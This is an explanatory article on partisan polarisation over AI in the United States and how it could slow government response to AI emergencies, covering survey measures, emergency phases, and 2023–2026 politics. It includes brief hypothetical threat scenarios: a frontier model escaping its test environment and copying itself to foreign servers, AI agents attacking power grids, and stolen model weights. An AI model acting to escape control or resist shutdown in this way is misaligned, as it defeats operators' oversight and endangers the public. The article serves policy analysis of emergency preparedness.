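# Political polarisation over AI and its effect on emergency response

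## Party division and what an AI emergency would demand of a government

Political polarisation over artificial intelligence (AI) is the division of political parties and their supporters over what governments should do about the technology. It affects ordinary policy, such as the rules for companies that build AI systems, and also the response to emergencies, when a government may have only hours to stop a system that is doing serious damage. To stop it, the government needs help from company engineers, state governors, legislators and judges, some of whom will belong to the opposing party or will have voted for it. Whether they help quickly depends partly on their views on AI and partly on their opinion of the people asking.

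### Disagreement and distrust

Issue polarisation means that supporters of different parties hold policy views that are far apart. Affective polarisation means that they dislike and distrust each other, whatever their policy views. The usual measure of this dislike is a survey question called the feeling thermometer (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019, *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States*). Respondents rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and researchers subtract each respondent's rating of the other party from the rating of their own.

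Two imaginary parties show how the measures can come apart. All the numbers are invented.

| | Party A's supporters | Party B's supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Want the government to be able to shut down a dangerous AI model | 70% | 68% |
| Average warmth towards their own party | 75 | 73 |
| Average warmth towards the other party | 20 | 18 |

The parties differ by 2 points on policy, but each side rates its own party 55 degrees above the other on the feeling thermometer. Most of Party A's supporters approve of the shutdown power, but they would doubt a president from Party B who used it. They might wonder whether the danger was real, or whether the president had singled out a company that gave money to Party A.

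Iyengar and colleagues hold that affective polarisation does not require extreme opinions, and that in some settings dislike grows while policy differences shrink. Other scholars see policy differences as a main cause of the dislike, and *Towards global equity in political polarization research* (2025) leaves the question open. An experiment in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) gives some support, at least in its own setting, to treating dislike and policy disagreement as separate. When participants saw agreement from the other party, their warmth towards that party rose by about 4 points and their affective polarisation fell by nearly 5, but the study's measure of attitude polarisation hardly moved.

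Partisan sorting means that views on an issue line up with party membership, even if the public as a whole has not become more extreme. Suppose that 50 of 100 voters want strict AI rules and 50 want light ones, and that each party has 25 of each. Ten years later the totals are the same, but Party A has 45 of the voters who want strict rules and Party B has 45 of those who want light ones. This can happen without anyone becoming more extreme, if people change parties or swap one moderate view for another. Political scientists most often use the term for the match between party and general ideology, though *Polarization of Climate Politics Results from Partisan Sorting* (2020) applies it to a single subject, as here. Sorting can increase dislike because, as Iyengar and colleagues note, it probably leads people to think their opponents are more extreme than they are.

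A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders that tells its supporters what position to take. A cue can also push the other party's supporters towards the opposite position. *In-Group Love, Out-Group Hate* (2024) describes people who take a position simply to oppose the other side, with mask wearing as an example. In the invented survey, if Party A's leaders denounced the shutdown as an abuse, support for the power among their voters might drop from 70% to 35%, widening the gap between the parties from 2 points to 33, perhaps within days. Agreement in a poll before an emergency is therefore weak evidence that the parties will agree during one.

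All of this applies to politicians as well as voters, but the two groups can differ. A legislator can vote against a measure that most of their own voters like. *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025) therefore treats the two groups separately.

### What counts as an AI emergency

An AI emergency is an event in which an AI system is causing, or is about to cause, severe harm, and a delay of hours or days makes it worse. Large job losses from AI might be severe, but they would not qualify, because a legislature could take a month to respond without changing the outcome much. A chatbot that falsely accuses a private citizen of a crime needs correcting at once, but the harm is too small to qualify. As a rough guide to what counts as severe, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold for a catastrophe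 at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage.

Three hypothetical cases show the range.

A developer is testing a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, as an agent that carries out long tasks without a person approving each step. The model escapes the test environment and copies itself to rented servers in two other countries. The developer switches off the original, but the copies keep running. This is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes accidents, such as many systems interacting too fast for people to intervene, from cases in which a system works to undermine human control. An accident calls for something like a circuit breaker, while a system that resists calls for escalating measures.

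In the second case, a criminal group uses AI agents to attack the control systems of several electricity companies. The agents do what the group wants. Power fails across a region in January, and hospitals switch to generators. Matthews reports in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* that a draft update of the federal plan for cyber incidents rates severity from zero to five. The top level, "black", covers an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives.

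In the last case, which involves no visible damage, an employee helps a foreign intelligence service copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) works through a similar scenario and concludes that the government would have few options after the theft, since nobody can "unrelease" the weights. It calls for most of the effort to go into prevention. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also urges governments to protect weights better.

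American officials use a narrower term, "control incident". In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security) issued voluntary guidelines for companies that train and test advanced agents. The guidelines, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. The runaway model fits this definition, but the attack on the power companies does not, because people directed it, and neither does the theft. Many control incidents would also be far too small to count as emergencies. NIST has planned separate recommendations for incidents of AI misuse and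 malfunction, focused on national security and public safety.

### Dividing the task

China's government has already fitted AI into its general scheme for emergencies. Its Emergency Response Law sets out four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response, and recovery. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI services, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues suggest measures for each phase. For prevention, developers would set thresholds of dangerous capability in advance and attach safeguards to each. For early warning, companies that rent out computing power would watch for models copying themselves. The response would include suspending access to a dangerous model, and recovery would include an inquiry that looks for failures without punishing anyone.

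Much of that is still a proposal. Zhang and colleagues observe that China's existing rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and only slightly with catastrophes. In one modest example of the system at work, central regulators moved quickly in early 2026 to restrict the AI agent OpenClaw in government agencies and state-owned enterprises after it spread through Chinese companies and local governments.

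China's third phase, response, combines deciding to act, giving a lawful order and obeying it. In the United States, different people do each of these, so a finer division suits the American case better: detect, warn, decide, order, comply and recover. Detecting and deciding need the least cooperation between the parties during the emergency, though all the other stages can require it.

Detection starts with the developer, whose staff can see what a model is doing. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, told Congress in October 2026 that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test, because the volume of data is so large. In government, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department,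 tests advanced models for safety and capability. Its official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in keeping with an executive order by President Trump that renames AI "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order. CISA watches for attacks on infrastructure, and intelligence agencies look for signs of theft. Wasil and colleagues would add regular government interviews with company researchers, who are often the first to notice that something is wrong.

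A warning has to reach someone with the power to act. Under the October guidelines, developers are asked, but not required, to notify the government. Zhang and colleagues describe two state laws that do require reports. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour limit for reporting safety incidents from January 2027. The first official to hear of an AI emergency may therefore work for a governor, who may belong to a different party from the president. Within the federal government, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA gave its staff guidance in November 2026 on what senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond.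 Warning the public is harder because voters from both parties have to believe the warning.

The decision belongs to the president. The Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of senior officials, would normally give advice. RAND, a research organisation, runs exercises that simulate such a committee facing an AI crisis. Wasil and colleagues think the government should halt a model's development, secure its weights, and bring together AI and national security experts within 48 hours of seeing signs that the model is improving itself out of control. A president can decide on all of these steps with members of the administration alone.

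It is less clear who would coordinate the work. For a major cyberattack, the draft federal plan has a coordination group, and the FBI investigates and counters the threat while CISA helps the victims. A newer task force covers AI in general. CBS News reported its creation on 4 October in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). That month the president also made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his "AI czar" (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). CISA has been absent from the administration's public discussion of the task force. Experts told Geller, in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026), that without CISA the group could have trouble dealing with the companies that run power, water and other infrastructure.

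A government's decision takes effect only once it becomes an order with legal force. Existing emergency statutes authorise some of these orders. For others, Congress has to pass a law, and most bills need 60 of 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, which usually requires votes from both parties. A company or a state can also challenge an order in court, and a judge can suspend it while the case proceeds.

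The next stage, compliance, involves more people than any other, and they will include supporters of every party. In the runaway-model case, a developer must shut systems down and cloud companies must cut off computing power, some of it abroad. In the blackout, electricity companies must disconnect equipment, governors must direct state agencies, and households must follow advice about power and water. Johnson notes that the October guidelines call for company executives to take part personally in decisions to pause or restart a project.

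Recovery covers repairs, compensation, an inquiry and deciding when to switch systems back on. Under the October guidelines, developers should verify containment before an agent resumes work. Congress controls federal spending and can hold its own investigation, so the opposing party is likely to influence both.

### Why hours matter

Ordinary regulation is slow on purpose. An agency publishes a draft, invites comments, revises the text and defends it in court, and these steps often improve the rule. Each year of delay exposes the public to roughly another year of the harm the rule would have prevented.

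Delay can do much more harm in an emergency, because the damage may multiply. Suppose that an AI-driven intrusion starts in 10 computer systems and doubles its reach every six hours (again, invented numbers). It reaches 160 systems after one day, 2,560 after two and 40,960 after three. A government that takes three days to act faces 256 times as many infected systems as one that takes a day. Real intrusions eventually hit limits, but delay does the most harm in the first days. In December 2026 CISA urged faster containment of intrusions by AI agents (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

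In a theft, a government can act usefully only until the copying finishes. After that, a fast response leaves it in nearly the same position as a slow one.

The reporting deadlines look long compared with these timescales. A developer that took all of California's 24 hours would use up half of the 48 that Wasil and colleagues allow for their first steps, and one that took New York's 72 hours would report a day after those steps should have ended. Officials who wait for a clearer picture may also find less evidence left to examine. Matthews cites CISA guidance from 2022 warning that the first two days after a cyberattack could bring confusion, failed communications and the loss of forensic evidence.

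There is also a case for caution. Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, told Matthews that organisations must choose between repairing software at machine speed, which can break essential systems, and repairing it slowly, which leaves them open to attackers who use AI. Ordering the shutdown of a widely used model carries a similar risk, particularly if a hospital depends on it. Officials will also rarely be certain. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) treats uncertainty about AI threats as a reason to prepare policymakers to respond quickly. That seems right for a short pause, which officials can lift the next morning if the alarm proves false. It is less clearly right for an order that would be hard to undo, and repeated false alarms would make people slower to obey later orders.

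## How AI became a party issue in the United States

Congress passed its first broad AI law, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 (*15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*), with little partisan conflict. The act coordinates federal research and contains a legal definition of AI. It was part of the annual defence bill, which President Trump vetoed for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode the veto. Six years later, Trump and the governor of California issued rival orders about what to call the technology.

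Presidents Biden and Trump took opposite sides on AI from 2023. Legislators, governors and donors were slower to divide along party lines, and for most of the period they disagreed within their parties at least as much as across them. In September 2026, Trump told his supporters that the danger from AI was a hoax and accused Democrats of spreading panic.

### A Democratic order and a Republican promise

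On 30 October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI. It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests, and the Commerce Department soon founded the testing body that became CAISI. Biden relied on existing statutes, chiefly the Defense Production Act of 1950, so he needed no vote in Congress. This let him issue the order quickly, but it also meant that no Republican legislator had voted for it and that a Republican president could cancel it without Congress.

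The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, saying that it held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology.

The second complaint came out of a quarrel over "woke AI". In February 2024 Google's image generator, which the company had tuned to show a wider range of people, drew Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniform, and Google suspended the tool's ability to generate images of people. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* traces the argument to the different meanings of "AI safety". Researchers first used the term for the danger that an advanced system might turn against humanity. Others then raised alarms about bias, and companies added "guardrails" to stop their chatbots from producing lies and hate speech. Many on the right saw the guardrails as political censorship. Elon Musk, who owns the AI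 company xAI, led an effort to make "safety" mean removing them.

A Republican who disliked Biden's order might therefore have been objecting to limits on speech, without having a settled view on the risk of losing control of AI. Members of the same party disagreed about catastrophic risk. When California's Democratic legislature passed a bill in August 2024 requiring developers of the largest models to guard against disasters, Musk supported it. Nancy Pelosi, a former Democratic Speaker of the House, opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it.

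AI policy in the executive branch changed with the party in power when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later, at a summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In July Trump released an "AI Action Plan" that called for removing burdensome regulations, and he signed an order barring the federal government from using models with ideological biases. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the plan and the order as achievements, alongside the end of Biden's "overreaching and harmful" policies.

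### Republicans against Republicans over state laws

In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. This was preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. Many Republicans outside Washington disliked it, and seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to remove the moratorium.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. He then negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a fellow Republican whose state had passed a law against AI imitations of musicians. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal and moved to strike the provision. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it.

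The 99 votes to remove the moratorium make the Senate look more united than it was. Cruz voted for removal once he had lost the argument, and others had little to gain by supporting a provision that was going to fail. Among the senators who sincerely opposed it, some wanted strict rules for AI companies, while others wanted to protect the powers of the states. The vote is good evidence that neither party would openly defend a ban on state laws with no federal rules in their place, but not that 99 senators wanted to regulate AI.

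Republican leaders failed that autumn to fit a similar ban into the defence bill, so Trump acted without Congress. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order he signed on 11 December, opens with an attack on Biden's "attempt to paralyze this industry" but targeted the states. It directed the Justice Department to form a team to challenge state AI laws in court, and it threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. The dispute divided Republicans, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, objected that an executive order could not override a state legislature.

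In June 2026, Trump issued another order, which let companies decide whether to submit new models for government review. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that in the same month the White House banned two of Anthropic's advanced models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get round their cybersecurity safeguards. It used export control law because there was no AI safety statute. Trump opposed regulation but was willing to restrict particular models on his own authority, which he emphasised in September.

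### Two networks of donors

The industry's money did not follow party lines either. It went mainly through two networks of super PACs, each with one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. The figures below come from Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, and Stan (2026), *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

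| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | August 2025 | Some months later |
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national set of rules overriding state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million), among others |
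| Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the money was not spent on elections. Leading the Future copied a method cryptocurrency companies had used in 2024, building up a large fund to punish candidates who favour strict rules and reward friendly ones in both parties.

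The networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million (about 42%) on the race for New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on frontier models, was seeking the Democratic nomination there. (Stan's figures for the two sides add up to rather more than Sledge's total.) Bores, whom Leading the Future opposed, lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the network beat a candidate without weakening his cause. Both sides of this contest, the most expensive of the primaries, were trying to influence Democrats.

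Both networks then held back from the races that would decide control of Congress. In late October Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told him that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. Candidates in close races had reason to fear the industry's support, because opponents could use it against them.

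### September 2026

Over the summer of 2026, AI developers' own warnings grew more alarming, particularly after OpenAI's models attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, in July. In early September, talk of human extinction spread widely on social media. A researcher who had just left Anthropic told the BBC that people inside AI companies were truly frightened about what might happen to humanity over the next two years, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (2026).

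On Saturday 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes his worry that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or more. He asked for independent oversight of how companies develop models, industry-wide regulation and international agreement, including negotiations with China.

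Several of his biggest rivals agreed with him. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that American competitive pressure was no excuse for recklessness. Garekar also counts Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Musk among those who agreed. Musk had spent 2024 campaigning against guardrails on what chatbots say, but he had never opposed guardrails to stop machines escaping control. But Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the advanced chips, thought the fears were overblown.

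Trump first responded on 13 September in Ireland, where he told reporters that whoever wins at AI wins, and that he wanted to keep America's lead over China. The next day he published many posts on his social network, Truth Social. He wrote that AI taking over the world was a "hoax", that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres was delighting China, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also telephoned Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience over the speaker that the robots would not take over.

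Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic and grouped the AI warnings with the Russia investigation, his impeachments and climate change, all of which he has called hoaxes. This was almost purely a party cue, since Republican voters could follow it based on their opinions of Democrats and the Russia investigation, without having one about AI agents. The accusation also didn't fit the people raising the alarm. Altman had met Trump at the Republican midterm convention in Dallas the week before, and Musk had been one of the largest donors to Trump's 2024 campaign.

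In the same posts, Trump also boasted of the "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power the government already had over AI companies, and said that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing bad, or potentially bad, things. A supporter who believed this might well accept a shutdown that Trump ordered, but dismiss a warning about the same danger from a company or a Democratic governor.

Other leading Republicans made different arguments. David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former "AI czar", focused on the companies' motives. He accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", in which established companies obtain rules that newer rivals cannot afford to meet. He wrote that if the unreleased models were so frightening, their makers could slow down without anyone's permission, and that fear of lawsuits gave them a selfish reason to do so. He had earlier described a "Doomer Industrial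 Complex", a well-funded network that he said included former Biden officials. Basu reports that he and his podcast co-hosts suggested the alarm was a "psyop" connected with the election season.

Sacks's strongest argument is about regulatory capture, because companies have often gained from rules that kept competitors out. That is a reason to examine the rules Amodei proposed, but it has no bearing on whether a swarm of agents could take over the internet. Sacks's advice to slow down alone also does not address Amodei's main point, that one company's restraint would not be enough while its competitors carried on.

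Vance was less dismissive. IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) quotes him saying that AI carried obvious risks, that the calls for a pause concerned the administration, and that it wanted to "regulate smartly". But it bothered him to see companies beg for regulation, which felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". He wanted Congress and the White House to agree on an approach that kept the country ahead of China. Speaker Mike Johnson thought the fear of extinction was overstated. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), he said the companies could "self-police" and that a moratorium on development would give China the advantage.

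The president called the danger from AI a hoax, while his vice president called it real. They could agree on a bill and still react very differently to a call reporting that a model had escaped.

Tillis was the Republican senator who most plainly rejected the word "hoax". He had cast the only vote for the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, and he still wanted industry to lead through a "Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate itself. Congress could then put some of the results into law. He was retiring, so he had no Republican primary to fear.

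Other Republicans disagreed more quietly, by working on bills with Democrats. John Thune of South Dakota, the Senate majority leader, was drafting one with Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, with help from Cruz. Josh Hawley of Missouri had joined Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut in proposing federal tests of advanced AI. Hawley was careful to praise the administration for already doing some testing informally, and said he only wanted to make it more formal. In the House, Jay Obernolte of California and Nathaniel Moran of Texas each had a bill with a Democratic partner.

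None of these bills was close to passing. Thune doubted that his would gain support, and several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that Tuesday. Democrats had no common plan either. Their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, pointed to Lori Trahan's work with Obernolte as an example of what the party was doing, but some of his colleagues disliked their bill because it would override state laws on AI development for three years. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak.

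Democratic candidates could still agree that Trump was wrong about AI regulation. 凤凰网 cites the Washington Post as reporting that they had made his resistance to it a line of attack for the midterms. Trump's posts and the Democratic campaign pushed the parties apart at the same time, regardless of what their members did in committee.

On 15 September, the day after the "hoax" posts, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon appeared at the same event in Washington to demand more human control over AI. Sanders is a left-wing independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, and Bannon is a former adviser to Trump with a following on the populist right. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, organised the event, called the Pro-Human Assembly. Sanders told the audience that regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue. Both men attacked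 the power of technology companies.

Sanders and Bannon disagreed about China, according to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026). Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to domestic rules. They could have supported the same domestic law, but would probably have given opposite advice in an emergency that required contact with Beijing. Neither spoke for a party's leadership. Sanders called Trump's ignorance of AI embarrassing in his speech.

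### One technology, two names

Later that month, at the UN General Assembly, Trump proposed renaming AI "super intelligence", arguing that "artificial" made it sound fake. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between that and "superior intelligence". "Super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 29 September he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to use the new term, or "SI", in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. The order exempted existing rules, contracts and grants.

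The order did not change the law. It used the 2020 Act's definition of artificial intelligence as its definition of super intelligence. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, which would include a spam filter. The technology industry usually uses "super intelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The order also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

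Trump did not originally adopt the new name to attack the companies. Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that he signed the order after a White House summit where technology executives signed a separate accord. Stanciuc describes a document Trump posted that bore his signature and those of six industry leaders, including Amodei, whose essay had appeared barely two weeks earlier.

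The choice of term soon became a sign of party loyalty. Trump called people who still said "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". Newsom signed a counter-order on 30 September that kept the old term in California's agencies. In December Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, guaranteed that the new Congress would not adopt "SI" except for models at or close to superintelligence. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports these reactions and gives evidence that the administration had trouble following its own rule. The State Department, for example, called one project its flagship effort on "Super Intelligence", then used "AI" four times further down the same page.

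The dispute is silly, but it could reduce trust in emergency warnings. Anyone who writes a warning must now choose a word from which readers may infer which side wrote it. Nobody has measured whether people trust a warning less when it contains the other side's term. Giella found mixed usage in federal agencies, which may make the word a weaker sign of the writer's side.

### The midterms

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that they took seven Republican-held Senate seats, giving them at least 54 of 100, and that the Associated Press expected them to finish with about 255 of the 435 House seats.

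It is hard to say how much AI contributed to the election results. The AI super PACs spent the most on a competitive race in South Carolina, where two committees linked to Leading the Future put $4.8 million behind Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either network lost. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Republicans did badly that night with or without AI money, and the losers included Republicans backed by Public First.

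The ballot measures are better evidence of public feeling, because voters were not choosing between parties' candidates. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of the 41 measures, but a voter can oppose a data centre because of electricity bills or noise without fearing the AI models it runs. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle, and Altman had conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

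The positions had softened only a little by early December. Anthropic and OpenAI were again asking for limits on the race between them, and Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raised the possibility that they wanted to block new competitors, which had been Sacks's complaint in September. Sanders declared AI a "national emergency" and called on Congress to pause advanced systems. He meant a danger that had been building for years, not an event that requires a response within hours. On 4 December Trump again praised the name "super intelligence", but he added that it might sometimes be "too super" and that the country had to be a little careful with it, a degree of caution absent from his September posts.

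Republicans control both chambers of Congress until 3 January 2027, when the new Congress takes office and Democrats take control of both. Trump remains president until January 2029. A Democrat will replace Cruz as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Cantwell is next in line for the post. Roy Cooper, a Democrat, will take Tillis's seat.

With 54 senators, Democrats would need six Republicans to overcome a filibuster. The pivotal legislator, whose vote decides whether a bill passes under the current rules, will therefore usually be a Republican. To override a veto, Democrats would need two-thirds of each chamber, including 13 Republican senators and about 35 Republican representatives if every member votes. Trump will need Democratic votes for any new emergency power he wants from Congress, and Democrats will need either his signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto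 to enact one he does not want.

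## Five views of the danger

Divided government will make new AI laws harder to pass, but researchers, campaigners, officials and party strategists disagree about whether party division is the main obstacle to handling an AI emergency well. Their positions fall into five groups, though some people belong to more than one.

### Party division is itself a major risk

People who fear party division most reason roughly as follows.

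1. Stopping a dangerous AI system takes help from people in both parties.
2. Once opposition to AI safety measures becomes part of a party's identity, its politicians and voters will resist those measures whatever the evidence.
3. American issues tend to become party issues unless somebody works to prevent it, and AI is already on its way.

They conclude that the response to an AI emergency will probably fail or come late unless the sorting stops.

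*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes how a quarrel among researchers could contribute to this process. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers who also worried about AI attacked the letter because they thought it drew attention to speculative dangers and away from harms the industry was already causing. People following the argument began to see an "Ethics" camp, which cared about bias, inequality and the treatment of workers, and an "Alignment" camp, which cared about machines escaping human control and perhaps killing everyone.

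Bristow and colleagues consider this division into two camps a caricature. People in both camps think technology companies take their responsibilities too lightly, and they support many of the same rules. They disagree about how likely an uncontrollable AI is, which affects what they think deserves money and attention, but many people combine positions in ways that fit neither camp. The caricature can still do harm if people start to conform to it. As people sort into camps, there are fewer "surprising validators", people whose support for a claim carries weight because their own side would not expect it. Senator Tillis was one when he rejected the word "hoax". Party politics could then take over the whole debate and lead to "regulatory deadlocks". Bristow and colleagues cite climate change and COVID-19 as warnings.

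In September 2024, Bristow and colleagues thought that the parties had not yet fully absorbed the AI ethics and AI safety camps. Researchers have since moved closer together, according to the forum post *The current AI strategic landscape*, which cites signs that AI ethicists are taking up safety concerns and that safety advocates are taking up social problems they used to play down. Bristow and colleagues would welcome that. But others who share their fear of party capture would rather keep a friendly distance from AI ethics, because American conservatives associate it with the left. A merger might improve the research but also make it easier for Republicans to dismiss all of it as "woke".

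Another worry is that AI experts bring the trouble on themselves. *You're an AI expert, not an influencer* warns them against posting about unrelated political causes, because an industry lobbyist who wants a senator to ignore an expert's warning can show the senator those posts instead of answering the warning. Max Winga makes a similar point in a forum comment, attributing the Pentagon's attacks on Anthropic as "woke" to experts' involvement in party politics.

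*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, gives a more general account of how the parties come to divide over a new subject. It examines state legislatures between 2019 and 2022 and identifies four things that can set off a party fight: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part, and which existing area of policy the subject gets attached to. Early AI bills often avoided all four. Their sponsors practised what the study calls "subsystem shopping", placing a bill in whichever area of policy was calmest. A sponsor might present a rule on algorithms as a matter of insurance pricing and keep it away from arguments about policing and race.

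Agreement between the parties became harder as lobbyists organised, AI became tied to subjects the parties already fought over, and legislators moved from study groups to binding rules. On this account, an order to shut down a model is especially likely to divide the parties because it is about as binding as a policy tool can be. But the study's evidence mostly predates ChatGPT, and its account explains the early agreement better than it predicts what comes next.

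Anton Leicht, a policy analyst, thought in early 2025 that the path ahead was "a lot more politically treacherous" than most observers believed (quoted in Pethokoukis, 2025, *The political economy of AI*).

The harm from party division would depend on how much the government has to do. Even in the bitter American dispute over guns, voters in both parties support keeping guns from people under domestic violence restraining orders. If a few uncontroversial measures are enough to contain a runaway model, they might keep support from both parties even while the parties fight over the rest of AI policy. But if containment requires broad control over computing power, the parties would almost certainly fight over that too.

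### Voters agree, and a few powerful people stand in the way

Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, who write about technology and democracy, blame the alliance between the president and the AI industry. In *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026), they argue that Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws defied voters in both Democratic and Republican states and gave the industry something it badly wanted. Others share their argument.

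1. Large majorities, including many Republicans, want the government to regulate AI.
2. Where the industry has less influence, politicians of both parties do regulate it.
3. In Washington, restrictions keep failing after donors and executives intervene.

So the obstacle is money and access to the president, and party division is mostly a distraction.

The best support for the claim that both parties will regulate AI comes from state legislatures. Fortune (2026) reports that an AI bill in Illinois passed almost unanimously in June 2026 despite a threat from Trump. Its Democratic sponsor said that Illinois was "pretty independent". Republican-led Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska and Democratic-led Colorado, Connecticut and Oregon all passed restrictions on chatbots that year.

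One episode in Washington, in which Democrats played no part, fits the argument closely. In May 2026 Trump was about to sign an executive order on AI when David Sacks, who had left his post as AI czar two months earlier, called him to object. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies both build advanced models, made similar calls. Fortune (2026) reports that the lobbying derailed the signing.

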